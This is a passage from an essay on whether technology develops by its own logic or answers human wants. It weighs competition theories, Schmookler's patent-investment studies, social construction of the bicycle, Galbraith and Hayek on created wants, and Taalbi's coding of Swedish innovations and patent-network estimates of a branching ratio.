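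Kelly argues that we can't sensibly answer questions about particular technologies, such as human cloning or self-parking cars, until we understand the tendencies of technology as a whole. Everything in it depends on everything else. We need saws to cut hammer handles, for example, and hammers to shape saw blades. Kelly sees the whole as one system, later named the "technium" in the book, that in some ways behaves like a very primitive organism. An email, for instance, travels in pieces along routes that nobody fixed in advance and is reassembled on arrival. The "wants" of the title are tendencies, such as those towards greater complexity and diversity, and Kelly does not claim that the system is conscious.

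The hammer and the saw are good evidence that technologies depend on one another, but interdependence doesn't give a system a direction. The email example is weaker still, because engineers designed the network to route messages around a blockage and could change it. Kelly also remarks that people nearly everywhere take up aspirin, cotton clothing, metal pots and telephones when they get the chance, because these are good things to have. That may well be true, but it is what we'd expect if people were choosing technologies to meet their own wants.

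Kelly goes further beyond Arthur than Ellul does. Arthur compares technology to a coral reef, which has no purpose or preferred shape, whereas Kelly thinks technology as a whole has tendencies of its own. Ellul and Winner don't give technology a goal, but they also go beyond Arthur by holding that people have largely lost the ability to set its direction. Arthur's claim about needs could be entirely correct even in a society that debated every new technology and rejected half of them.

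### Competition as a substitute for intention

The strong position can be criticized as mysticism, since technology has no mind with which to follow a logic of its own or make anyone serve it. Winner fairly denies that occult forces are involved, but his denial doesn't explain how the process works. The best reply, from *Erewhon*, is that nothing has to intend the outcome if people who decline a useful technology lose ground to people who adopt it. Veblen's typewriter worked this way among business firms.

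Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, has turned this reply into a general theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies differ in their technologies and the institutions that go with them, and some combinations make a society richer or better at fighting. Societies with those combinations grow, conquer others or are imitated, while the rest shrink, submit or copy them. After enough rounds of competition, most surviving arrangements are ones that competition favoured, whatever people thought of them at the start.

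Japan illustrates this. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports. Within about twenty years a new government had built a railway, introduced conscription and begun to abolish the samurai's privileges. Japan's rulers could see what might happen without foreign technology, whether or not they liked it. Winner noticed, but did not fully explain, that modernizing countries often reorganize themselves before the technologies that require the reorganization have arrived. Competition explains this too, because these countries can see what their rivals have.

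Given enough time, this mechanism can spread a technology without converting anyone to it. Suppose farms with a new machine grow 1% of a country's grain, and their output rises by 5% a year while other farms' output rises by 2%. Even if no farmer switches, the farms with the machine will grow half the grain after about 160 years. If their output rises by 12% a year instead, it will take about 50 years.

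The example also illustrates the condition Dafoe stresses most, the scale of analysis. A researcher who spends ten years studying one valley will find farmers arguing about the machine, adapting it and sometimes refusing it for good reasons, while one who studies the whole country over two centuries will see that farmers adopted it in the end. Dafoe argues that the first researcher, who emphasizes how people shape technology, and the second, who emphasizes how technology shapes people, can both be right about what they are studying.

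The mechanism also depends on other conditions. The people who refuse must have rivals who can reach them, so an isolated island can refuse for a long time. The technology must help with fighting or producing, which excludes a great many inventions. The rivals must be unable to agree to abstain and enforce the agreement. And competition selects for a design only if it works better than the alternatives, so it might force every country to have railways without determining how far apart the rails should be. Where these conditions are not met, people can refuse more easily, and some societies have done so.

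Competition is hard to reconcile with reverse adaptation, although both seem to support the strong claim. In Winner's account, large organizations can cultivate wants and choose their own missions because they have escaped market discipline. One of his examples, taken from Galbraith, is General Motors, which in the 1970s looked big enough to set its own terms. It spent the next thirty years losing customers to Japanese and other rivals, and went bankrupt in 2009. A company that has to match its rivals can't indefinitely ignore what buyers want. So a technology might escape human control because competition is fierce or because it is absent, but the two explanations can't easily apply to the same case.

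Arms races are much better evidence than markets for the strong claim that people's wants, taken together, do not steer technology. An army that turns down a better gun can lose a war, whatever consumers prefer. When a firm fails because it turned down a better machine, it fails because customers buy from someone else, usually because the rival's product is cheaper or better. The firm had little choice, but its customers did, and their wants created the pressure on the firm.

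## The case that human wants and choices decide what gets invented

People who think that human wants drive invention can accept nearly everything Arthur says about refineries. An engineer can spend a career on catalysts that no motorist has heard of, but the demand for those catalysts is derived, in Marshall's sense, because it ultimately comes from people who want to travel.

Put like that, the argument is nearly true by definition. It becomes a claim about the world if it says that invention far along the chain speeds up, slows down or changes direction when people's wants do. Economists call this *demand pull*. The rival idea, *technology push*, is that invention follows from whatever has newly become possible. (That is a claim about the supply of knowledge and parts, so evidence against it isn't evidence against Arthur's claim about demand.)

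### Patents and investment

The economist Jacob Schmookler looked for demand pull by counting patents. His *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962) compared American patents with investment in railways, farming, papermaking and oil refining, using data from 1836 to 1957. The railway data were the most complete, with about 90,000 patents.

Railway patents rose and fell with railway investment for about a century. Share prices reached their all-time high in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. At other turning points, too, patents usually followed investment by one to three years. Schmookler dated each patent by its grant, generally a year or two after the application, so inventors were probably busiest at about the time the railways were spending most. This timing makes it hard to argue that each burst of invention caused the burst of investment that accompanied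 it.

Schmookler also tested whether major inventions came before changes in railway investment. His team listed about 250 important railway inventions, and he settled doubtful dates in favour of the inventions coming first. Even so, they led investment at only six of fourteen turning points, lagged at six and tied at two. Investment itself seems to have followed traffic. Schmookler's explanation is that a better brake is worth more when railways are buying a lot of rolling stock, so an inventor with a half-finished idea has more reason to finish it.

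The inventions that founded the railway industry are an exception, because nobody could invest in railways before railways existed. Kim and Lee found a similar pattern in the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip. Technology push was stronger at first, and demand pull became stronger later. Demand pull therefore seems to explain an industry's later development better than its beginning.

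In oil refining, patents grew in two waves, the first when people wanted kerosene for lamps and the second, from about 1908, when they wanted petrol. Arthur could cite the second wave as support, since the car created the demand for petrol. Schmookler argues that the car itself depended on demand. Engine-driven road vehicles dated from the eighteenth century, and steam buses ran on some English roads in the early nineteenth until vested interests drove them off. Cars caught on around 1900, when enough people had the money and the taste for private travel, and in 1962 they had still not transformed life in India or China. China has since grown much richer and become the world's largest car market, as we would expect from Schmookler's account. But he goes too far in suggesting that the industry could have arrived nearly a century earlier if the rich had wanted mechanical toys. Early steam carriages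 were heavy and the roads were bad, and demand alone would not have produced a light engine.

Patent counts also give trivial and great improvements the same weight. *Schemes of Practical Utility*, a study of notable American inventors between 1790 and 1865, partly addresses this problem. It found that important inventions were also strongly associated with market size, and that their inventors clustered in southern New England and New York, where cheap transport had expanded trade. However, cheap transport is itself a technology, so earlier invention created some of this demand.

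Comparisons between industries also support demand pull, though less firmly than Schmookler thought. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, summarizes Schmookler's later work on up to 23 industries between 1936 and 1950. Industries that invested more had more patents on the capital goods they used, such as plant and machinery, and investment accounted for 85–92% of the variation in these patents. Scherer repeated the test with patents issued to 443 large American companies in 1976 and 1977, which he sorted into 245 industries of use. In his data, investment accounted for about 54% of the variation. Industries with twice the investment had roughly 60% more capital-goods patents, whereas Schmookler had found that patents rose in proportion to investment. For patents on materials, the link with demand was much weaker still.

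Scherer also looked at which industries the inventions came from, and there the state of knowledge mattered a great deal. Sales alone explained 24% of the variation in patenting, but sales and the type of technology together explained 81%. This was because an extra dollar of sales went with seven or eight times as many patents in organic chemicals and electronics as in mainly mechanical industries.

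This evidence is compatible with Arthur's claim that most demand comes from technology, as the model with a branching ratio below one suggested. Patents on capital goods directly serve the needs of existing production. In Schmookler's records of important inventions, the stated stimulus is almost always an industrial problem, and only about 7% of the patents in Scherer's sample had purely consumer uses. Schmookler shows that the amount of such invention depends on how much people are spending, but he mostly assumes that the spending follows what consumers want. Railway investment, for example, is itself spending on technology, and much of the traffic behind it was freight for industry.

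### Needs and market demand

Other researchers went further and concluded, mostly from studies of individual firms, that market demand was the dominant influence on innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed these studies and found many of their conclusions invalid, mainly because the studies defined demand too broadly. Economists define market demand as the quantity that buyers would purchase at each price. The studies also counted many other influences as demand, including needs that nobody had yet offered to pay to meet.

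The difference matters because needs are nearly unlimited. People wanted a cure for tuberculosis for thousands of years before the first effective antibiotic for it appeared in the 1940s, so the need can't explain the timing. If a study counts any problem noticed by an innovator as demand, it will find demand behind every innovation. Some of the studies also looked mainly at products that had reached the market, so they naturally found buyers. Mowery and Rosenberg conclude that demand is necessary but not sufficient. One reason, given by Kline and Rosenberg (1986) in *An Overview of Innovation*, is that the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of an aircraft engine, however much airlines would pay to save fuel.

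This criticism weakens the studies of firms more than it weakens Schmookler's work, because he measured spending. But spending data are often missing, and researchers still have trouble finding a substitute. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million records of electronic components to forecast advances in 204 capabilities. Information about the mix of products on sale and the competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts based on past advances alone. That would count against demand pull if the product mix were a good guide to what buyers value, but M'Hamdi and Jeong point out that the mix doesn't measure this directly.

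Studies of the supply side had similar trouble. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) recall that Project Hindsight, which the US Defense Department funded, credited most technological growth to engineering and to projects with a definite mission. The National Science Foundation then funded Project TRACES, which credited most of it to basic research. Pinch and Bijker thought the researchers had asked the wrong question by treating science and technology as two well-defined things.

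### The bicycle and its several problems

Economists usually take people's wants as given and ask how strongly they influence invention. Pinch and Bijker ask who decided what the problem was, and their best-known example is the bicycle.

The usual bicycle of the 1870s was the high-wheeled Ordinary, or penny-farthing. Pinch and Bijker describe how it looked to different "relevant social groups", each made up of people who see the same thing in it. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among these groups. Young men liked the Ordinary partly because it was fast and hard to ride, but women in long skirts saw it as unsafe because they could easily fall off. Whether a new design was an improvement therefore depended on which group was judging it.

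According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes, John Boyd Dunlop thought the air-filled tyre was the best cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists weren't bothered by vibration, and few other people liked the tyre either, since it was ugly and awkward to engineer. The sporting cyclists were won over when it turned out to make bicycles faster. By about 1898 cyclists took the air tyre and the diamond-shaped frame for granted. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of an argument *closure*, and here it happened because the groups changed their minds about what the tyre was for.

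Arthur would presumably list vibration among the needs that the bicycle created, but it was a defect only to riders who minded it. If this is typical, a count of "the needs of technologies" depends partly on whose complaints designers listened to. Klein and Kleinman explain more generally, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, that the technical facts usually leave room for several designs, so a different one could have won.

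How much room people have to choose varies. Trevithick's locomotive broke its rails, and no group of observers could have seen that as a success. Even the air tyre won because it made bicycles faster, which agreement could not have done. The bicycle case also has critics. Pinch and Bijker have debated it with the cycling historian Nick Clayton, and *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether their approach can handle conflict between groups. That is a serious weakness in an argument that people choose their technology, because some groups have much more say than others.

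### Niches that people build

Researchers in strategic niche management argue that people often have to build a niche for a new technology, whereas Arthur's term "opportunity niche" suggests a gap that already exists for an inventor to find. A radically new technology tends to be promising but perform poorly at first, so ordinary customers won't buy it. It survives because somebody with money, often a government or an army, expects it to improve and protects it from competition. Meanwhile, the market develops along with the product as designers learn what the technology can do, users find out what they want from it, and officials work out how to regulate it.

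In 1958 solar cells were much too expensive for household electricity, but the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried them because price hardly mattered in orbit. From 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar power, and the orders that followed helped manufacturers cut costs. People had wanted cheap electricity all along, but a large market for solar panels existed only because legislators created one.

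Arthur could fairly cite the satellite, which needed a source of power, as a technology that created demand for another. The German market supports his argument less well because it depended on a political decision that could have gone the other way. Still, people can't build niches at will. Many protected technologies never get beyond pilot projects, and an unexpected development elsewhere can make a carefully built niche useless. The people who build niches are also a small group, mostly officials and companies, and the taxpayers or customers who pay may not want the product. So these cases are better evidence that somebody chooses than that most people get what they want.

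### Judging a technology by its alternatives

The historian David Edgerton thinks much of this debate focuses on when technology is invented, rather than when it is used. Edgerton (1999), in *From innovation to use*, argues that historians of technology, including those influenced by sociology, have mostly studied innovation and confused it with technology. Most of the technology that people use at any time is old, and strategy+business' interview with Edgerton, *Technology and Its Discontents*, opens with the examples of aspirin and the internal combustion engine. Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, also concludes from Edgerton's book *The Shock of the Old* that the technologies we notice most are often not the ones that matter most. For instance, the German army of the Second World War is famous for its tanks but relied heavily on horses.

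Edgerton also wants historians to ask what people would have used instead. If moving a ton of grain costs $10 by rail and $11 by canal, every farmer will use the railway and it will look indispensable, but it saves only $1 a ton. The economic historian Robert Fogel did this kind of calculation for the United States of 1890 and concluded that doing without railways would have cost only a few per cent of national income.

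This is a problem for anyone who infers from a technology's wide use that people had no choice about it. If a slightly worse alternative was available, they could have refused the technology and lost little. But the argument only works for one technology at a time. Farmers could have managed without railways because they had canals, but they would have done much worse with neither. Canals also need locks, dredgers and barges, so a country that had chosen them would still have had many technical needs. Edgerton's method weakens the claim that people must serve any particular technology, but it has little bearing on whether most invention answers technical needs.

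### Wants that sellers help to create

The hardest objection to this position is that technology and the people who sell it shape what people want. Winner took much of this argument from John Kenneth Galbraith. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argues that as a society gets richer, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them. This can happen passively, as when one person's new car makes a neighbour want one, or deliberately, when producers advertise. A later edition of the book puts American spending on advertising at about $110 billion in 1987.

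Galbraith says we can't defend higher production by saying it satisfies wants if it also created them. He imagines a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. We would applaud any effort to supply him. But if he had bred the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also thinks that wants which need advertising can't be very urgent, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

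Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in 1961, in an essay that now appears in DiLorenzo's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He fully agrees that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest by seeing what other people enjoy. But he denies that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody felt a need for literature before anyone had produced it, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen's novels did not originate with him. He argues that if Galbraith were right, her novels and most of civilization would be nearly worthless.

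Hayek is clearly right on this point. Steve Jobs said in 1998 that people often don't know what they want until you show it to them, and the Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* connects his remark with this dispute. The iPad fits Galbraith's description exactly, since nobody wanted one before Apple made it, but that doesn't show how much its owners value it.

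Hayek's second argument is that no producer can determine what people want, because its rivals and the buyers' own friends and neighbours influence them too. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions would have some force if a producer could decide what consumers will want. Ford launched the Edsel in 1957 with an enormous advertising campaign, but too few people bought it, and the company dropped it at great expense in 1959, a year after Galbraith's book came out.

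This argument is weaker when applied to producers as a group. Rival car makers' advertisements may cancel out in their effect on which car people choose, but they all encourage people to want a car, and hardly anyone has a comparable budget to promote walking. Hayek describes the combined effect of producers' efforts as just one element in the environment that forms people's tastes, but neither he nor Galbraith measures how large that element is.

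Galbraith and Hayek argued about whether learned wants deserve to count, and buyers' wants remain a reason for producing things even if they are learned. But the question about invention is where wants come from, and on that Hayek concedes as much as Galbraith asks. If we learn nearly all our wants from what others already make and use, those wants can't be an independent source of invention.

This makes it hard to measure how much demand comes from technology. A person's wish for a faster phone would not exist without earlier phones, so it seems to come from both the person and technology. Counting every learned want as technological would make Arthur's claim true almost by definition, and tracing every chain of demand back to a buyer makes it false in the same way. A useful count has to separate the owner's wish for a faster phone from the phone's need for a battery, even though both depend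 on the phone.

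## How much invention answers needs that earlier technology created

The economic historian Josef Taalbi made a rough count of this kind for Sweden, sorting more than three thousand innovations by what prompted them. The reliability of such a count depends on its categories, because needs like the phone's need for a battery arise in several ways, and some are much more clearly the needs of technology than others.

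### How supporting technologies arise

Some new devices won't work without something that nobody supplies yet. *What drives innovation?* (Taalbi, 2017) describes the three-way catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. Saab-Scania and Volvo each developed one and introduced it in 1976 in new models for the American market. Lead in petrol stops the catalyst from working, so the converter was of little use in Sweden until unleaded petrol gradually came on sale there from 1986. Saab-Scania then designed an emission system for Swedish weather and driving conditions, and in 1989 launched an engine built to run on unleaded petrol with a catalyst.

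In other cases the new device works, but the equipment around it can't keep up, as with Kranzberg's lathe. In 1969 Nathan Rosenberg, who later joined David Mowery in criticizing the studies of market demand, called this a technical imbalance. He used the term "compulsive sequence" for what happens when correcting one imbalance exposes another.

One of Rosenberg's cases is high-speed steel. Around 1900 Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White, at Bethlehem Steel in Pennsylvania, found a way to treat tool steel so that it stayed hard even when red hot. Tools made from it could cut metal several times faster, but existing lathes couldn't withstand the strain or deliver the power. Machine builders therefore redesigned the frames, gears and controls. They had to do much the same again in the late 1920s, when tungsten carbide tools that cut even faster were introduced.

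This example fits Arthur's claim very well, since the problem and the solution both lay inside the machine shop. But Rosenberg was mainly explaining the direction of invention, not the amount. If machine builders hadn't been strengthening lathes, they would presumably have been improving something else. An imbalance can change what engineers work on without increasing the total amount of invention, and counting what prompted each invention won't show whether the total increased.

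Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, borrowed the military term *reverse salient* for a similar idea. The term refers to a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest, and Hughes used it for the lagging part of a technological system that holds back the whole. In Edison's lighting system of the 1880s, that part was distribution. Edison supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which required copper wires so thick that serving customers much more than a mile from the power station was unprofitable.

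Edison's remedy was to add a third wire. For a given amount of power, the fraction lost in a wire falls with the square of the voltage, so doubling the voltage allows wires with a quarter of the cross-section. Edison put 220 volts between two outer wires and ran a middle wire between them, so that each lamp still got 110. Three quarter-size wires need only 37.5% as much copper as two full-size ones, but this saving was not enough. The lasting solution came from rivals such as George Westinghouse, who used transformers to raise alternating current to a high voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end.

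A part lags only relative to what somebody is trying to do. Edison's system worked well enough for people who lived near the station, and copper was a problem because Edison wanted to reach more customers and compete with gas. It isn't obvious whether to count this as a need of the technology or of the business. Anyone who sorts thousands of inventions by origin has to make this kind of judgment repeatedly.

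### What prompted 3,377 Swedish innovations

Taalbi's evidence comes from 15 trade journals covering Swedish manufacturing and business services between 1970 and 2007. Researchers searched them for new or significantly improved products from Swedish companies and found more than 4,000. The analysis uses the 3,377 that reached the market and were the subject of an edited article. It leaves out methods that firms kept for their own use, and small improvements seldom got into the journals. Coverage of important products seems good, since the database includes 74% of the post-1970 entries on one list of major Swedish innovations and 86% of those on another.

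The coders recorded a problem only if the article said an innovation's developers were trying to overcome one, and a technological opportunity only if the article mentioned a new technology or discovery that had contributed to the innovation.

| Origin | What it covers | Innovations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | An obstacle or dissatisfaction that the developers set out to remove | 1,517 | 44.9% |
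| Technological opportunities | A new technology or scientific advance that made the product possible | 1,379 | 40.8% |
| Market opportunities | A customer requirement or unfilled market niche, where no problem came first | 471 | 13.9% |
| Routine search | Better performance along a familiar path, and nothing else | 457 | 13.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some innovations had more than one origin. Taalbi reports that 69.6% responded to a problem, a technological opportunity or both. About 16% therefore responded to both, and about 30% to neither.

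The 45% figure is close to the majority that Arthur's claim requires, but it counts problems of many kinds, not only needs of technology. Taalbi divides problems into economic ones such as rising energy prices, environmental ones such as waste, problems of the working environment such as noise, technological bottlenecks, and a miscellaneous group. Only the bottlenecks clearly match what Rosenberg and Hughes had in mind. They became a more important source of innovation in the second half of the period, as telephone and internet networks expanded. For example, when the Swedish telephone company Telia sent high-resolution television pictures over a new type of fast connection called VDSL, the technology still lacked the modems and network components needed for a commercial service. Two years later Telia's research company launched a set of chips for VDSL, developed with a French manufacturer.

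In the 1970s, by contrast, most of the problem-solving innovations addressed economic, environmental and workplace problems. The share that addressed bottlenecks must therefore be below 45%, and is probably well below.

Technology also caused some of the other problems, which raises the number again. The mining company LKAB launched a new rock bolt in 1970 to prevent collapses and injuries. LKAB and other mining firms kept developing similar devices because large-scale mining methods were making the rock less stable. Taalbi discusses the bolts under the working environment, but they could equally count as a supporting technology for large-scale mining or as an answer to the miners' wish for protection from collapses.

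The 41% for technological opportunities is weak evidence for or against Arthur's claim about demand, because it shows that new parts were available, most often microelectronics, but not who needed the result. For example, the control systems of driverless factory trucks were too bulky and limited until integrated circuits solved the problem. The circuits were an opportunity, the bulky controls were a bottleneck, and the factories wanted to move goods with fewer people.

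The share is much higher when innovations are counted by who used them. Taalbi (2018), in *Evolution and structure of technological systems*, extended the data to 2013 and recorded which industries used each innovation, dividing innovations with several users equally among them. Of 3,685 innovations, the equivalent of about 3,248, or 88%, went to particular industries. The rest went to consumers or were too general to assign. This fits Scherer's finding that few patents had purely consumer uses. If any need of a producer counts as a need of technology, Arthur's claim easily holds.

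That test is too generous, because the user industries include health care, and a hospital that buys a better scanner is buying it for patients. Trade journals written for manufacturers are also likely to miss toys and kitchen gadgets. Still, the 45% and 88% figures are worth comparing because they come from essentially the same database. Most of these innovations served production, but according to the articles, far fewer began with a technical problem in production.

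### The trouble with coding causes

Coders can record only the causes that the articles reported. Taalbi (2014) explains in *Innovation as Creative Response* that these articles often relied on interviews and press releases. A company launching a product has a reason to present it as the solution to a problem, because that helps sell it. This probably inflates the figure for innovations attributed to problems, though we can't tell by how much.

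Taalbi's thesis describes one example of the coding in detail. In 1973 the Swedish firm Masonite began research that led to a new system of building with wood-based materials. The trade journal's article mentions both the energy crisis and a timber shortage, and Taalbi reasonably classed the innovation as a response to an economic problem, the shortage. But timber was short partly because felling had reached the legal limit, sawmills and paper mills were competing for the supply, and ultimately people wanted houses. As with the factory workers' homes, a coder could attribute the building system to either the needs of an industry or the demand for housing.

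Classifying an invention by its immediate cause can mislead even when that cause is correct, as the catalytic converter shows. The converter was a response to concern about air pollution, which legislators had turned into limits on exhaust. Saab-Scania then developed an engine for unleaded fuel to meet the converter's requirements. Classified by immediate cause, the converter answers an environmental problem and the engine answers a technical requirement. Yet there would have been little reason to develop either without the concern about pollution. Counting more adaptations to the converter would make technology's share look larger, even though the process would still have the same underlying cause.

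Mistakes can also go the other way. The market opportunity category includes customers' requirements, and many of these customers were manufacturers with machines to run. If an engineering firm asks its supplier for a stronger drill, the request may be counted as a market opportunity even though the need comes from the firm's equipment.

Smaller decisions also affect the totals. A problem for one firm is often a market opportunity for another, and in those cases Taalbi recorded the problem, so the 14% for market opportunities is deliberately low. In the thesis, 305 innovations in electronics, software and telecommunications, about 9% of the 3,377, count as responses to technological opportunities under a broad definition but not under a narrow one. Because decisions can affect this many innovations, a result of 48% or 53% for the needs of technology would not establish whether the true share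 is below or above half.

### Stimulus from suppliers and from users

One way around the problem is to ignore stated causes and look at which innovations tend to follow which others. If new technologies create needs, invention should spread backwards from users to suppliers, as when a new car leads to work on fuel. If new technologies mainly provide parts, it should spread forwards from suppliers to users, as when a new chip leads to work on robots.

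Taalbi tested both directions in a network study. For each industry and five-year period, he added up the innovations that its usual suppliers had launched in the previous five years, giving more weight to suppliers whose innovations mostly went to that industry. He did the same for the industries that usually used its innovations. Across 44 industries, a 1% increase in the supplier measure was associated with 0.38% more innovations, and a 1% increase in the user measure with 0.34% more. Together the two measures explained 30% of the variation.

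Part of this is only because some industries are always inventive and tend to deal with one another. When Taalbi compared each industry with its own average and allowed for changes common to all industries, the effects fell to 0.22 for suppliers and 0.15 for users, but both remained statistically significant.

The effect from users is probably the best quantitative evidence for Arthur's claim about demand, and it is what we would expect from Rosenberg's lathes. In *Development blocks in innovation networks*, Taalbi also found that the groups of industries that exchange innovations are stable over time and often have strong ties between users and suppliers.

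Another explanation is that suppliers are responding to a bigger market, not to a technical gap. An industry that is launching many products may also be growing and buying more equipment, and Schmookler showed that patents on capital goods follow spending. Taalbi's results give some reason to doubt this explanation. For innovations between particular pairs of industries, past flows of innovations explained 15% of the variation in new ones, whereas ordinary trade, similarity of skills and several other measures of closeness together explained only 0.3% (for 1995–2011). If suppliers were just following their customers' spending, trade should have explained more. But the market explanation remains possible, because the trade figures cover materials and components that industries use up in production, and Schmookler's strongest results were for machinery and other capital goods.

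The study also covers only innovations that Swedish firms supplied to Swedish industries. This probably makes the supplier effect look too small, because many important new parts, such as microprocessors, came from abroad.

### What patents add

Patent studies have far more data and often find stronger effects, but those effects mostly run in the direction that least supports Arthur's demand claim. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) used 1.8 million US patents to measure how much each field of technology draws on the others. If patents on coatings often cite patents on miscellaneous chemistry, miscellaneous chemistry is "upstream" of coatings. They measured these links for 1975–1994 and used them, with the number of recent upstream patents, to predict patenting in 1995–2004.

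A field with 10% more expected patents had about 8% more actual ones, even when the prediction left out the field's own earlier patents. The predictions explained 55% of the variation between fields, though large fields tend to stay large whatever happens upstream. They explained 14% of the variation in changes within fields. Across 353 narrower classes, 10% more expected patents went with only 3–4% more actual ones.

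The field of coatings and that of nuclear and X-ray technology illustrate the pattern. Both had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984, but nuclear and X-ray technology drew heavily on electrical measurement, which then grew much more slowly than the branch of chemistry that coatings drew on. After 1995 patenting grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology. Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether stimulus from downstream fields could explain their results and found that the upstream flows accounted for them.

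Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied nearly ten million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017. They estimated their model on data up to 2002 and forecast patenting in each of about 650 fields for the next fifteen years. Using the citation network reduced forecast errors, measured as a percentage of the true number of patents, by 20 percentage points on average. The reduction was 28 points when they also gave the model the future growth of the neighbouring fields, which a real forecaster wouldn't know.

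Their model has a parameter that looks very like a branching ratio. In simplified form, with β for the strength of the network,

growth of a field = growth from its own research effort + β × average growth of the fields it draws on

where the average includes the field itself. If research effort contributes the same growth *a* everywhere, every field settles at *a*/(1 − β), which has the same form as the earlier formula for inventions, *u*/(1 − *m*). Pichler and colleagues estimate β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 over ten. Above 1, growth would keep accelerating. At 0.85 the network multiplies the growth that comes from research effort by almost 7, and at 0.94 by almost 17.

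It would be a mistake to read this as showing that each invention calls forth 0.94 of another. β relates growth rates to growth rates, and the links that carry it are citations, which show what knowledge an invention drew on. The estimate also compares fields with their neighbours over the same years, so anything that raised patenting everywhere at once, such as a change in patent law, could make β look larger. (The network does matter. When Pichler and colleagues rewired it at random, the correlation between a field's growth and its neighbours' growth fell to around zero.)

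A similar caution applies to Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018). *Technology networks* examines fields in a self-reinforcing part of the patent network, where each field gets knowledge from another field in the group. At the start of the data, these fields had about twice as many patents on average as the rest, and by 2011 ten times as many. We would expect this if technology builds itself, but fields with many patents also have more chances to form links, so their size may be as much a cause of their membership as a result of it.

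Patents record an invention's parts better than the need it answers. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, found that 77% of US patents granted between 1790 and 2010 combine at least two of the patent office's technology codes. This is good evidence for Arthur's account of how people make new technologies. But the codes describe what is new in an invention, and we can't tell from a code for superconductors whether the inventor was trying to improve a power cable or a hospital scanner.

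One patent study found no evidence that users stimulate invention. Hötte (2021), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, combined patent citations with records of which industries buy from which, for 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012. Industries patented more when the industries whose patents they cited had been patenting more. Growth in an industry's own market didn't bring more patents, and greater use of its patents by others went with slightly less patenting. The first of these two results is some evidence against Schmookler's view, and the second against Arthur's. Hötte suggests that heavy use by others may indicate that a technology is mature.

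This result and Taalbi's result for users measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. In the patent network a "user" is an industry that cites an invention, and in the Swedish data it is one that uses the product. A carmaker that needs a lighter battery may never cite a battery patent. The Swedish data also leave out routine improvements, which make up a large share of patents. Taalbi's measure is closer to what Arthur means by a need, although it is based on one small country and a few hundred observations.

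### Estimating the branching ratio

None of these studies estimates a branching ratio for invention, and there doesn't appear to be a published figure for technology as a whole. The statistical tools do exist. A *Hawkes process* is a model in which events happen at some background rate and each event temporarily raises the chance of more, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate at time *t* is

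λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

where μ is the background rate, the *t*ᵢ are the times of past events, and φ is the boost from each one as it fades. The total boost from one event is the branching ratio. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes that below 1 it is also the fraction of events that earlier events triggered, which matches the earlier calculation for inventions.

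Counts of events per period are enough for a rough estimate of the branching ratio. If events are independent, the variance of the counts equals their mean, but events that trigger one another come in bunches, which raises the variance. Over long enough periods, the branching ratio is roughly 1 − √(mean/variance). With a mean of 100 events per period, a variance of 100 gives a ratio of 0, a variance of 400 gives 0.5, and a variance of 2,500 gives 0.8.

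Anything else that causes bunching will look like triggering. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026), which applies the method to company failures, adjusts for this because the economic cycle can make many firms fail together without one failure causing another. Swedish innovation has the same problem, since the energy crisis of the 1970s prompted a cluster of heat pumps, biofuels and energy-saving machines. A naive estimate would count many of these as triggered by others in the cluster.

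Researchers have begun to use these models on patents. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) models AI patents in eight groups. Each publication can raise the rate in its own group and in the others, and public reactions also affect the rate. But timing alone can't show whether an earlier technology created a need for later inventions or became a part of them. Ten inventions may follow a better laser because it needs ten supporting devices or because it is useful in ten products, and only the supporting devices belong in the ratio that Arthur's claim depends on.

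A direct estimate would need the same random sample of inventions as a fair test of Arthur's claim, with a record of which earlier technology, if any, created each inventor's problem. The Swedish shares can still show how much the answer matters if they are treated as branching ratios in the earlier model. If technology created every problem in Taalbi's data but prompted none of the other innovations, the ratio would be 0.45, and total invention would be about 1.8 times what human wants start directly. If every innovation that went to an industry met a need created by technology, the ratio would be 0.88, and the multiple would be more than 8. Both ratios are well below 1, but neither is a real estimate, and the model leaves out a great deal.

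Patent texts might provide a larger sample. Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023), in *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, analysed the wording of 6.5 million US patents and found much information that citations miss. Inventors often describe the shortcomings of earlier devices, so a program could in principle extract the problem that each patent addresses. But the patent system shapes what inventors write. European rules, for instance, require an application to make clear the technical problem that the invention solves, so even the inventor of a toy has to present it as the answer to one. Counting those statements would therefore make nearly all invention appear to answer technical needs. Interviewers could instead ask inventors, soon after the event, what their inventions were for, but this would be slower and more expensive.

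## Whether complementary inventions arrive on their own

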